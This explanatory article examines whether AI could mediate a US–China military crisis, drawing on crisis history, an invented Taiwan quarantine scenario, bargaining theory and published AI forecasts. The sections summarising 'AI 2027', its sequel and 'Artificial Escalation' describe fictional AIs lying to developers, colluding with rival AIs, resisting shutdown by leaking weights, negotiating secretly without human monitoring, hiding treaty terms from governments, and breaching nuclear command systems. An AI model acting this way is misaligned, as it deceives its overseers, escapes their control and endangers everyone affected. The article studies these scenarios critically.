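# AI as mediator in a US–China military crisis

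## How a US–China crisis escalates and what AI could do in one

AI mediation in a military crisis is the proposed use of artificial intelligence to pass information or proposals between two governments in dispute, with the consent of both. The United States and China have the most at stake, because both have nuclear weapons and build advanced AI systems, and they disagree about Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China regards as its own territory. As far as the public record shows, no AI system has mediated a crisis between nuclear powers, so arguments about whether AI could do this rely on indirect evidence from past crises, wargames, experiments with AI models, bargaining theory and current diplomacy.

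### Crises and escalation

Political scientists commonly define a military crisis as a situation in which leaders see a threat to a basic value or interest, believe they have limited time to respond, and think war has become more likely. Michael Swaine (2024) uses this definition in *Avoiding the Abyss*, a paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in US foreign policy. Because the definition depends on what leaders perceive, one government can be in a crisis while the other barely notices. In October 2020, Chinese leaders feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election. Swaine counts the episode as a crisis, although he calls it a misunderstanding.

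Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder with 44 rungs, and "escalation ladder" is now the usual name for any ranked list of hostile actions, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Researchers use these ladders to measure escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) cut Kahn's ladder to 30 options to test large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. In his simulated crises, he described each option to the models in words and left out the rung numbers, because real leaders think about actions such as "limited strikes", not numbered rungs.

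The ladder is an imperfect metaphor for escalation. It doesn't show how a crisis can spread to new places and new kinds of target without becoming more violent. Climbing a ladder also takes effort, whereas governments can slide into a worse position without trying.

A crisis can escalate deliberately, inadvertently or accidentally, and each route calls for a different remedy. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain by it. For example, in 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea on either side of Taiwan to show its anger and resolve. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts intentionally, but the other side finds the action more threatening than it was meant to be. Accidental escalation is a hostile event that no leader ordered, such as a collision, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. Payne included accidents in his simulation.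 With a small probability, the program replaced a player's chosen action with a harsher one and told only that player. The opponent saw the action and had to guess the intent, much as a real government would.

Threats may deter a government that is considering deliberate escalation, but they do little to stop one that doesn't know it is about to cross a red line. That government needs information, which its rival may be reluctant to give because explaining a red line often reveals a weakness. After an accident, a quick, credible explanation helps prevent escalation.

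Historians can point to few wars that began without a leader deciding to fight, so not every collision should be treated as a near-war. Accidents and misreadings are dangerous because of how leaders may choose to respond. Better information can also do little to stop a government that wants war. *The Worsening Taiwan Imbroglio*, from the Quincy Institute, argues that crisis management assumes neither side is seeking a military conflict, and that it will almost certainly fail if one side provoked the crisis on purpose and means to win at any cost. An AI mediator would have the same limit.

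### Nine crises since 1949

*Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine's paper for the Quincy Institute, lists nine major US–China crises: the Korean War, the Vietnam War, four confrontations in the Taiwan Strait (1954, 1958, 1995 and 1996), the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a collision between two military aircraft in 2001, and the scare of October 2020. Other scholars could reasonably count more. Swaine refers readers to a longer list by Tyler Jost, and his own list omits both the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 and a near-collision at sea in 2009, which he describes elsewhere in the paper as a serious crisis.

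Korea was the worst case. In 1950, Chinese leaders repeatedly warned Washington not to send forces across the 38th parallel into North Korea. American leaders thought they were bluffing, believing that China had too many problems at home and feared US conventional and nuclear power too much to intervene. China did intervene, and the two armies fought until 1953.

Vietnam went differently. Washington wanted to intensify its campaign against North Vietnam and at first did not know how China would respond. China made visible preparations for a larger role, and through clearer channels it conveyed that it wished to avoid direct conflict and would answer American moves only in kind. The two governments reached a tacit understanding: if the United States limited its involvement, China would send no troops into the war. (Swaine counts two of the nine crises as direct military conflicts, presumably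 Korea and Vietnam, which sits oddly with his account of Vietnam as a clash averted.)

The contrast between Korea and Vietnam is the best historical evidence that communication prevents wars between the United States and China. But these are only two cases, and they are not independent, because by the 1960s American leaders had already learned from heavy losses in Korea that Chinese warnings could be serious. Nobody can say how much of the later restraint came from the better channel and how much from the memory of Korea.

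During the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, the US and Chinese governments had no direct, real-time line of communication. The United States made nuclear threats, partly because its leaders thought nothing less would deter Mao Zedong. Swaine judges that Mao's aims were more political than military, and that the threats almost certainly sped up China's effort to get nuclear weapons.

By 1995 officials on both sides knew each other and could talk directly. The crisis that year began when the Clinton administration, under domestic pressure, reversed a commitment and gave Taiwan's president a visa to speak at Cornell University. China responded with exercises and missile firings, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier group. The confrontation ended peacefully, but it convinced many Chinese that their country must never look so weak over Taiwan again. It also contributed to the military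 build-up of the following decades, which could make a later crisis more dangerous.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a clear case of accidental escalation, and its course depended partly on how American officials worded their response. American aircraft hit the embassy by mistake during the Kosovo War. Chinese officials refused at first to communicate, and when contact began, American officials expressed "regret" but did not apologise. Tension began to ease only after President Clinton apologised, on 10 May and again on 13 May, and ordered US missions in China to lower their flags to half-mast. Many Chinese still believe the bombing was deliberate.

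Swaine thinks that, apart from the approach to war in Korea, none of the nine crises carried a high likelihood of major war. Leaders mostly avoided extreme ultimatums and respected each other's red lines. This record is only partly reassuring, because China was weaker then and had more reason to back down. It could do little about American carriers in 1996, but today it has a far stronger navy and a growing nuclear arsenal.

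### How each side misreads the other

Swaine's later manual for American officials, the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, describes what tends to go wrong in each capital, with information current to August 2026. It draws on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency and US Pacific Command funded the project. This contact was unusually close, but the evidence still comes from people playing leaders, not from leaders in a real crisis. Swaine also writes that outsiders understand the Chinese decision process only dimly.

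President Xi Jinping would make all the key decisions in a serious crisis. His purges and emphasis on loyalty have narrowed the circle around him and given its members little reason to challenge his views. Military and civilian intelligence reach the top through separate channels, and subordinates tend to delay or soften bad news for fear of punishment. One well-informed Chinese contact told Swaine that Xi would probably become involved only if there had been shooting or a death. Still, Swaine thinks Xi's consolidation of power has probably made decisions somewhat quicker and better coordinated than in 2001, and senior leaders can probably now watch live video from the site of an incident.

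American leaders worry most about the credibility of their alliances. They fear that if Washington gives way over Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines will doubt its promises to them. Chinese leaders similarly believe they cannot be seen to lose control of territory. Each government can therefore make a threat early in a crisis and then find no politically safe way to withdraw it.

Some of the weaknesses are worse in combination. Chinese leaders usually do not answer messages until they have agreed among themselves what caused the crisis, what position to take and how they want it to end. American officials tend to read the silence as hostility. They also like to have the two presidents talk by phone early, and if Xi has to speak before his government has settled its position, he may feel obliged to take a rigid, accusing one. Americans are also inclined to dismiss China's early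 verbal warnings as empty, as they did in 1950, unless troops or ships move too. Both governments tend to assume that everything the other does is part of a coordinated plan.

Even attempts to calm a crisis can escalate it. In one simulation that the Quincy Institute paper describes, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the centre of the crisis to reduce tension. The Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing to attack, because the carrier was leaving the range of Chinese missiles while the carrier's aircraft could still reach the fight. This reaction completely surprised the Americans. Cyber operations are also easy to misread, because a government that finds an intruder in its networks may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to destroy.

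### An invented crisis

The following crisis is invented, but its opening resembles current events. China has stepped up activity off Taiwan's east coast since June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol* (2026). In *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships*, Ben Blanchard (2026) reported for Reuters that Taiwan's coast guard had complained that month about Chinese ships claiming jurisdiction over merchant vessels and asking where they had come from and where they were going. MarineLink's *Taiwan “Expels” Chinese Ships from Restricted Waters* (2026) describes seven Taiwanese coast guard vessels confronting four Chinese government ships south-west of the island, with the two sides trading warnings by radio. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island* (2026) gives China's official version, that these are routine patrols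 which protect fishermen and keep navigation orderly.

A country that wanted to go further could use a quarantine, in which coast guards inspect ships in the name of law enforcement, instead of a blockade. In a blockade, a navy closes off a coast, which is traditionally an act of war. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, rates a quarantine as more feasible for China than a blockade or an invasion, and more likely in the near term. The invented crisis starts the same way as one of the CSIS scenarios, with Beijing announcing "enhanced customs inspection rules" for cargo ships and tankers entering Taiwan and avoiding the word "quarantine" to limit foreign objections.

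- Day 1: China announces new customs rules, and its coast guard begins to stop and inspect merchant ships bound for Taiwan. The United States objects and sends warships to the area.
- Day 3: A Chinese coast guard cutter and a US destroyer collide. Neither capital ordered it, and each blames the other.
- Day 5: A Chinese military communications network fails. The cause could be an American cyberattack, a technical fault or a stray AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself and has gone beyond its instructions. Neither government knows which.
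- Day 6: Both governments raise the alert levels of their forces.

The inspections on Day 1 are a deliberate escalation, though Chinese leaders may consider them a mild one. They treat "white-hull" coast guard ships as less provocative than "gray-hull" naval ones. Americans tend to judge a ship by what it does rather than its colour, so the inspections look like the start of a siege to officials in Washington.

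The collision on day 3 is accidental, but from China's perspective, a navy ship has just struck a coast guard ship. Swaine's Quincy Institute paper identifies this as the kind of threat that Chinese decision-makers may find highly escalatory. American officials call Beijing and get no answer, because Chinese leaders are still working out what happened and who is to blame.

Day 5 does not fit any of the three categories, because the answer depends on what caused the failure, which nobody has established. American leaders know that they ordered no attack, but they may be less sure what their own software has done. Even if they were sure, they would have to persuade a Chinese government that has every reason to expect a denial. The stakes are much higher if the failed network carries any part of China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and networks through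 which a state detects an attack, controls its nuclear weapons and sends orders to them. Chinese leaders would be extremely sensitive to any apparent threat to that system.

On day 6, both governments escalate inadvertently by raising their alert levels as a precaution. Chinese players in simulations, and some Chinese military writers, have treated preparations for a strike as a first strike that justifies a forceful response.

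### Five jobs for AI

Swaine writes in the Quincy Institute manual that both governments already use AI to speed up strategic decisions, and Payne reports that defence ministries and intelligence agencies around the world are exploring it for analysis and planning. LLMs suit much of this work because so much of it involves text, such as intelligence reports, intercepted messages, statements to translate and draft agreements. AI could do at least five jobs in a crisis, which differ in who controls the system and how much it can decide.

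| Job | Who controls the system | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | One government | Which facts to bring to officials' attention, and how likely each explanation is |
| Adviser | One government | Which actions to recommend; leaders choose |
| Messenger | Both governments, or a third party that both accept | How to translate and deliver a message, but not its substance |
| Mediator | Both governments, or a third party that both accept | What to ask each side, what to pass on within agreed limits, and what to propose; either side can refuse |
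| Guarantor | Neither government alone, under the terms of a settlement | Whether a party has broken the terms, and whether an agreed consequence follows |

On day 5, an AI analyst in Beijing would compare the network's records with known faults and methods of attack, and might report that a fault is the most likely cause. It could do this in minutes, and it has no career to protect when the news is bad. But the officials who run it do, and they can still withhold its report. The finding would also carry little weight abroad, because Washington has no reason to trust a Chinese government system, just as Beijing would see no reason to trust an American one.

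An adviser also recommends a response, such as holding the alert level and sending an explanation of the collision. Officials formally make the decision, but the adviser's influence depends on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. That tendency is unlikely to weaken when officials are tired and short of time. Swaine sees benefits in using AI for crisis decisions, including faster warning and fewer human errors, but he fears that it could shorten decision times, create false confidence in "data-driven" assessments and favour threats over de-escalation. If each side has an adviser, two cautious governments could escalate faster than their leaders can follow. Analysts and advisers overlap considerably, and the term AI adviser covers any system that serves only one government.

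Messenger is the most modest of the roles that require both governments' consent. The AI would translate each statement, confirm that it came from an authorised official and flag words that carry a different weight in the other language. In 1999 it might have pointed out that "regret" would not sound like an apology in Beijing. Swaine has proposed that the two governments agree on a glossary of crisis terms, ranked by severity, and an LLM could apply one consistently at any hour. However, it could not make either government reply, and it would relay false statements as accurately as true ones.

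A mediator does more than a messenger with the information it receives. On day 5, each government might give it confidential records from its own networks. The mediator could then tell both that the evidence is consistent with a fault, without showing either side the other's records. It might also propose that both cancel their alerts at the same hour. It is useful because it knows things that neither side would tell the other, but this is also why both would hesitate to use it. A system that holds the secrets of two militaries is an obvious target for spies, and each side will suspect that the other has tampered with it. The broader term "AI mediator" covers the messenger too, since both pass information or proposals between governments that have agreed to the arrangement.

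An AI guarantor would start work once the two sides had a deal. Suppose China agrees to stop the inspections and the United States agrees to withdraw its warships. Each fears that it will keep its side of the deal and the other won't. The system would track the ships by satellite and radio signals, announce any breach and perhaps trigger a penalty that both had accepted in advance, such as the return of the warships. The question of control is hardest in this role. The system would guarantee very little if either government could switch it off, but if neither could, both would have given a machine authority over the consequences of their own military moves. They would have to agree to that within days of a collision at sea.

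## Published scenarios in which AI prevents or ends a US–China war

Forecasters and campaigners have published several stories about what AI might do in a confrontation between the United States and China. The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, an American research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its stories start with a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. The group expects the leading country to gain a decisive military advantage, so that the race ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender". In its stories the two countries usually reach a deal, which AI systems usually arrange. Whether humans gain anything from the deal depends on whether the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers or users did not intend.

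### Two deals between superintelligences

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a story with two endings, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they discarded many drafts. They wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added a second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They say that much of the result is guesswork.

Before the two endings diverge, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research. A Chinese company, DeepCent, steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, has been lying to them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down.

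In the race ending of "AI 2027", OpenBrain continues developing its AI. China's leader fears that American AI could overthrow his government, and his own experts have made him afraid of misalignment, so he offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the US president why anyone would stop while winning. He agrees with them, and the US turns down a chance for human diplomacy.

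By then Agent-4 has secretly designed its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It also privately agrees with DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 then persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, including the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries arm themselves with drones, robots and new missiles.

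In 2029, after much AI-assisted debate, the two governments agree to stop. Under the central term, which the AIs propose, both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, supposedly built to want America and China to flourish. International monitors watch the old systems being replaced. But Consensus-1 has inherited the aims of the two AIs that designed it. It presides over great prosperity until mid-2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

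The AIs in this ending prevent a war between the United States and China because they do not want to fight each other, but they also did much to create the danger. An official in either capital would have seen an alarming build-up followed by wise advice from the AIs, and could not easily have distinguished this from honest mediation.

The slowdown ending begins with a 6–4 committee vote. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts the model down and builds a new series, called Safer, whose early versions reason in English that researchers can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, but the US government gives it the computing power of its American rivals, and China begins to consider war. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international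 inspectorate, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither believes that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty.

Later in the scenario, in February 2028, the president consults Safer-3, an honest, superhuman AI adviser. It tells him he could do nothing, race hard or make a deal, and warns that racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear war. The president chooses to race despite the warning.

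The second is a summit in June, where the AIs steer the talks through earpieces on the American side and laptops on the Chinese side. The Americans say that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China shares the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Chinese leaders suspect a trick, so the Americans offer tests that China can run itself. Older Chinese models run them and report that DeepCent-2 is fine. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall. The American warning is true, but Beijing has no good reason to believe it. This is the closest *AI 2027* comes to the problem a real mediator would have to solve.

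The AIs break the deadlock without permission in July, when DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China and asks what it can get. Safer-4 has the stronger position, so it takes the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 takes the rest. For a few extra percent, DeepCent-2 would also let the United States replace China's government. The two AIs draft a decoy treaty that publicly gives both countries nearly everything they want. Another Consensus-1 will enforce both the treaty and the private bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty.

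In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, peace holds after AIs broker a treaty between the United States and China, and life goes well for most people. But around 2030, China's government falls in a bloodless coup after its own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress protests. Because the treaty leads to the Chinese leadership's overthrow in this scenario, China's actual leaders would have reason to be wary if an American official proposed a similar one.

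The terms also depend on a large American advantage in computing power. The scenario mentions in passing that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* objected that such a war could cut the United States off from Taiwanese chips and leave the two countries about equal. OpenBrain would then have no lead to use for making its AI safe.

### An adviser that argues for restraint

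The AI Futures Project's early 2026 sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, changes the *AI 2027* scenario by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it and having Agent-4 resist being shut down. It also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent.

Agent-4 sees that OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. In China, the copy joins forces with DeepCent's model, which becomes Deep-2. When the US president orders Agent-4's shutdown, it posts its weights across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that America got rid of it because it would not serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, start using it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of many weapons, but they put their chance of taking over the world at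 only 10 percent. Much of that chance depends on turning humans against one another, so a world war would help them.

On 4 December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran says it will keep attacking until the United States stops advancing its AI, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but their own model, Elara-3, dissuades them. It argues that ignoring such threats might normally be rational, but that the AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of them and do not fear retaliation as human leaders do. It adds that the United States is well placed to make a deal. Washington destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further.

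The hostile AIs conclude that they probably cannot push the escalation far enough, and they contact Elara-3 directly, with no human monitoring the exchange. They would probably lose an all-out conflict. They ask for generous terms anyway, because Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. The AIs settle on the following terms:

- Deep-2 gets the rights to 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. The two hostile AIs leave Earth to Elara-3.
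- In public, the governments sign an AI arms control treaty. Until better methods are ready, they enforce it by shutting down roughly 90 percent of the world's computing power for AI and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips.
- A new AI, again called Consensus-1, takes over enforcement. Under a secret clause it will also uphold the division of space, and outside the AIs only the highest levels of the US government know this.

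Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and officials there accept the bargain because they see no alternative. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments that rely on them only about the treaty. The economy suffers badly in 2028 and some people want to withdraw, but the AIs in every country advise their governments not to. Decades later the Chinese government falls, having learned too late that Deep-2 betrayed it, and humanity permanently loses three-quarters of space.

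Elara-3 is the clearest case in these stories of an AI talking a government out of escalation. It succeeds partly because the author puts it in an unusually favourable position. It is honest, it has correctly identified who is behind the threats, and the president's team is willing to listen. Even so, it agrees terms for most of the universe before any human has authorised it to negotiate.

In comments after the story, Kokotajlo calls its pattern of sudden upheaval and then a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He writes that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. He still takes the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies. The exercises are weak support, since the same group runs them and writes the scenarios.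 The author thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into world war, and he chose the branch in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but neither worked.

### AI that turns an accident into a nuclear war

*Artificial Escalation* is a short film with a written backstory from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its AI systems are much weaker than those in *AI 2027*, and none of them is plotting anything. In the story, the US military has added a program called TLDR to its command network to analyse events and suggest responses. Its developers trained it until its advice closely matched that of human experts, and it has done well in several earlier incidents near Taiwan. China has a very similar system.

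In October 2032, a Chinese drone malfunctions during an exercise and strays into Taiwan's airspace. Chinese commanders try to warn the other side, but the message does not get through in time. TLDR correctly identifies the drone as unpiloted but able to carry weapons, and Taiwanese commanders choose from its list of options and shoot the drone down. China's cyber forces have been waiting for an excuse to test an AI hacking agent, and the Chinese system treats the test as a priority and proposes it. The agent's developers had discouraged it from entering nuclear command systems but had not blocked it. The agent breaks into America's nuclear command, control and communications system by sending a carefully written fax to a machine in Nebraska.

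After that, the decisive moves take seconds. Each side's software detects the other's rising alert and raises its own. TLDR readies American missile defences, which it can do without human approval. The Chinese system has learned from Chinese experts that the United States would do this at the start of a first strike, although American planners meant to do it late to avoid alarming China. China's software begins to move and protect its missiles, which automatically triggers a campaign to feed false data to American systems. TLDR now receives contradictory reports unlike anything in its training.

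Humans approve the largest steps, but their approval makes little difference. An American operator relays TLDR's recommendation of DEFCON 2, the second-highest US alert level, and the recipients accept it with little pushback, as if it were an order. Chinese operators agree to send underwater drones closer to American missile submarines. One drone, programmed to avoid capture, destroys itself beside the USS Nebraska and sinks it. American cyber forces then disable 176 Chinese warheads, and Taiwan fires 34 conventionally armed cruise missiles at the mainland. Because these missiles can also carry nuclear warheads, Chinese leaders conclude that a first strike has begun and launch their own nuclear missiles, about an hour and a half after the drone went astray. In total, 1,023 nuclear warheads reach their targets, and nearly eight billion people starve.

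The institute wrote the backstory to illustrate the risks that worry it, and it made the film's world unusually fragile. Before the crisis, China has made its nuclear forces ready to launch on warning, the United States has refused inspections of the missiles it gave Taiwan, and neither government has set up a reliable way to talk to the other. Those human choices cause the war as much as the software does. The plot still has a clear advantage over the AI Futures Project's stories because it requires only mediocre AI advisers and an ordinary malfunction, not superintelligence. It also has an obvious role for a modest AI messenger, which might have delivered and authenticated the first Chinese warning before anyone fired.

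The AI Futures Project's sequel avoids a similar ending partly by stipulating that neither Agent-4 nor Deep-2, though both are superhuman hackers, has managed to compromise any country's nuclear command systems. If they had, Elara-3's good advice might have come too late.

### A deal that governments make for themselves

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and in it humans negotiate the settlement before a war threatens. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander 2026) explains that the scenario's American leaders make only good decisions, while other countries behave as they plausibly would. Alexander contributed some of the scenario's writing and is sympathetic to it.

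The United States proposes joint regulation of AI, and China accepts because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two countries locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Together they let AI advance, pause it in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human geniuses, and use those systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, once the two countries are very certain that the AIs are trustworthy, they give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders continue to make ordinary policy, but the AIs would refuse if a leader tried to launch missiles for no reason.

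In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country discourages cheating by building its data centres where its rival could seize them. China's go in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that if the deal collapsed, either government would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, worries that if this threat fails, a renewed race could go much faster than the one the deal had stopped, because the deal would have left the world with a huge stock of computing power.

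Other critics doubt that the plan is politically feasible. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan describes in detail how to make computing power visible and how to destroy it, but has no procedures for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that many of the inspection systems do not exist yet, and complains that the plan treats Taiwan as a side issue. The objection about Taiwan is the more damaging one for a military crisis, because a dispute over the island could break the agreement long before 2040.

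### What the peaceful outcomes assume

Writing a scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent and what it depends on, but a scenario is not evidence that its events are likely. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even if it makes the story more vivid. If a peaceful ending needs five independent conditions, each with a 70 percent chance of being met, all five would be met only about 17 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real conditions would not be independent.

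Alexander credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. This is some evidence for its views on technology, but much weaker evidence for its account of how Chinese leaders would behave, and all these scenarios come from American organisations.

Safer-4 and Elara-3 are advisers that start negotiating, and Consensus-1 is a guarantor, so none of the AIs in these stories is strictly a mediator. The peaceful outcomes depend on five assumptions.

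- Capability: the AIs must find and sell a settlement that human diplomats could not. The AI Futures Project argues for this at length, with separate forecasts of when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will then be. The loudest objection to Plan A, according to Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that superintelligence is not coming any time soon.
- Alignment: at least one AI must be honest with its own government. In *AI 2027* the authors argue for a method, which is to keep the model's reasoning readable and learn from the faults it reveals, but they assume that the method works. The sequel's author says that Elara-3 turns out well partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. In neither work do two honest AIs represent the two rivals, although that is the case a designer of crisis mediation would most want to see.
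- Access to leaders: the AI must reach the people who decide, and they must take its advice. The authors give a reason for the first part, since leaders come to depend on systems that have served them well. They largely assume the second. Safer-3's president hears about the option of a deal and rejects it, while Elara-3's accepts one, and the difference comes mainly from the writer's choice. In Beijing, where subordinates delay bad news, access could be harder still.
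- Consent: both governments must agree to the terms. In *AI 2027* and its sequel the AIs get around this by hiding the real terms from at least one government, so those stories offer no account of informed consent. The authors of Plan A do argue that China would agree, and simply assume that the United States would.
- Enforcement: neither side must be able to gain by cheating. The authors argue for inspections, chip controls and shutdowns in some detail, and the sequel's author stresses that such measures work only because people in his story invested in them beforehand. That Consensus-1 would faithfully do what its designers intended is an assumption. Even the superhuman AIs that build it in the sequel are not entirely confident of that.

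## What a mediator has to change for two governments not to fight

In the AI Futures Project's stories, AIs prevent a war by finding a deal that human diplomats missed. Bargaining theory tries to explain why such a deal usually exists, why governments miss it, and which causes of that failure a mediator can address. Most of this theory is about human mediators, although one experiment used a computer as the mediator.

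### Why a settlement usually exists

War costs both sides something, so both would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders often fail to do this. He imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

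The same reasoning applies to territory or influence. Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let government A win a war against government B with probability *p*. Let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the harm that war does to A and B, measured on the same scale. A can then expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This interval, called the bargaining range, is as wide as the sum of the two harms, so it should be very wide for two nuclear powers.

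Fearon's result holds only if the two sides can divide the prize finely and their leaders dislike all-or-nothing gambles. He also treats each government as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars. Real leaders may be irrational, or may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon accepts that this matters in practice, but he asks why even careful leaders fight.

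He gives three reasons. Governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may face a commitment problem, in which one side would later have reason to break the deal and cannot prove that it won't. Or the stake may be impossible to divide, though he finds this explanation much less convincing than the other two.

### One secret and a 30 percent risk of war

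An example with invented numbers shows how private information can cause a war. A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them, and each has a 0.5 chance of winning it in a war. Whoever wins, A would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, so it expects 0.4 from war. Only B knows how much it would lose from the fighting. A resolute B would lose 0.05 and expects 0.45 from war, so it will let A have up to 0.55 of the prize. An irresolute B would lose 0.3 and expects 0.2, so it will let A have up to 0.8. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is resolute.

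| A's demand | Resolute B (30%) | Irresolute B (70%) | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | Fights | Accepts | 0.68 |

The larger demand gives A 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 on average, so A makes it. This is not a mistake, even though it leads to war 30 percent of the time. Even a resolute B would have preferred a deal giving A between 0.4 and 0.55 to fighting, but A risked war to get more. A would switch to the cautious demand only if it thought B was more than 62.5 percent likely to be resolute.

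*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Likewise, in the example, A makes the same demand whichever B it faces, so the theory gives the 30 percent chance of war but cannot identify which crises end in it.

A would learn nothing if B announced that it was resolute. If A believed the announcement and lowered its demand to 0.55, an irresolute B would make the same announcement, because its share would rise from 0.2 to 0.45. A therefore keeps demanding 0.8. Fearon proves more generally that if A does not choose randomly among demands, announcements that don't themselves affect either side's payoff change neither the demand nor the risk of war. A hotline would carry B's words faster without making them more believable. Telling a mediator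 doesn't help either, because if the mediator believed B and A believed the mediator, an irresolute B would gain the same 0.25 by lying.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg three days earlier, and the warning had little effect on Berlin. Governments can also use a mediator to mislead, as the German chancellor did when he pretended to go along with a British plan for a mediation conference, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor.

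A government can make its words more believable through actions such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking its leader's reputation at home, but only if an irresolute government would hesitate to take them. Mobilisation meets this condition because it creates a real danger of war. American officials who discount Chinese verbal warnings until ships or troops move are in effect asking Beijing to signal in this more dangerous way.

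Secrets about military strength cause similar trouble. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. When the two sides' estimates of their chances add up to more than 100 percent, the bargaining range shrinks and can vanish. In Fearon's $100 example, if both players were sure of winning, neither would take less than $80. Japan had better intelligence than Russia and knew how much its own army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about it, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

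### When a government believes a mediator

A mediator can do more if it has its own information about B, perhaps from intelligence or other governments. Suppose the mediator in the example correctly tells a resolute B from an irresolute one nine times out of ten, and reports honestly. If it reports "resolute", A's belief that B is resolute rises from 30 to 79 percent, and A makes the cautious demand. If it reports "irresolute", the belief falls below 5 percent, and A demands 0.8. War now happens only when the mediator mistakes a resolute B for an irresolute one, so the chance of war falls from 30 percent to 3. A's average payoff also rises slightly, to 0.70, so A has a reason to listen.

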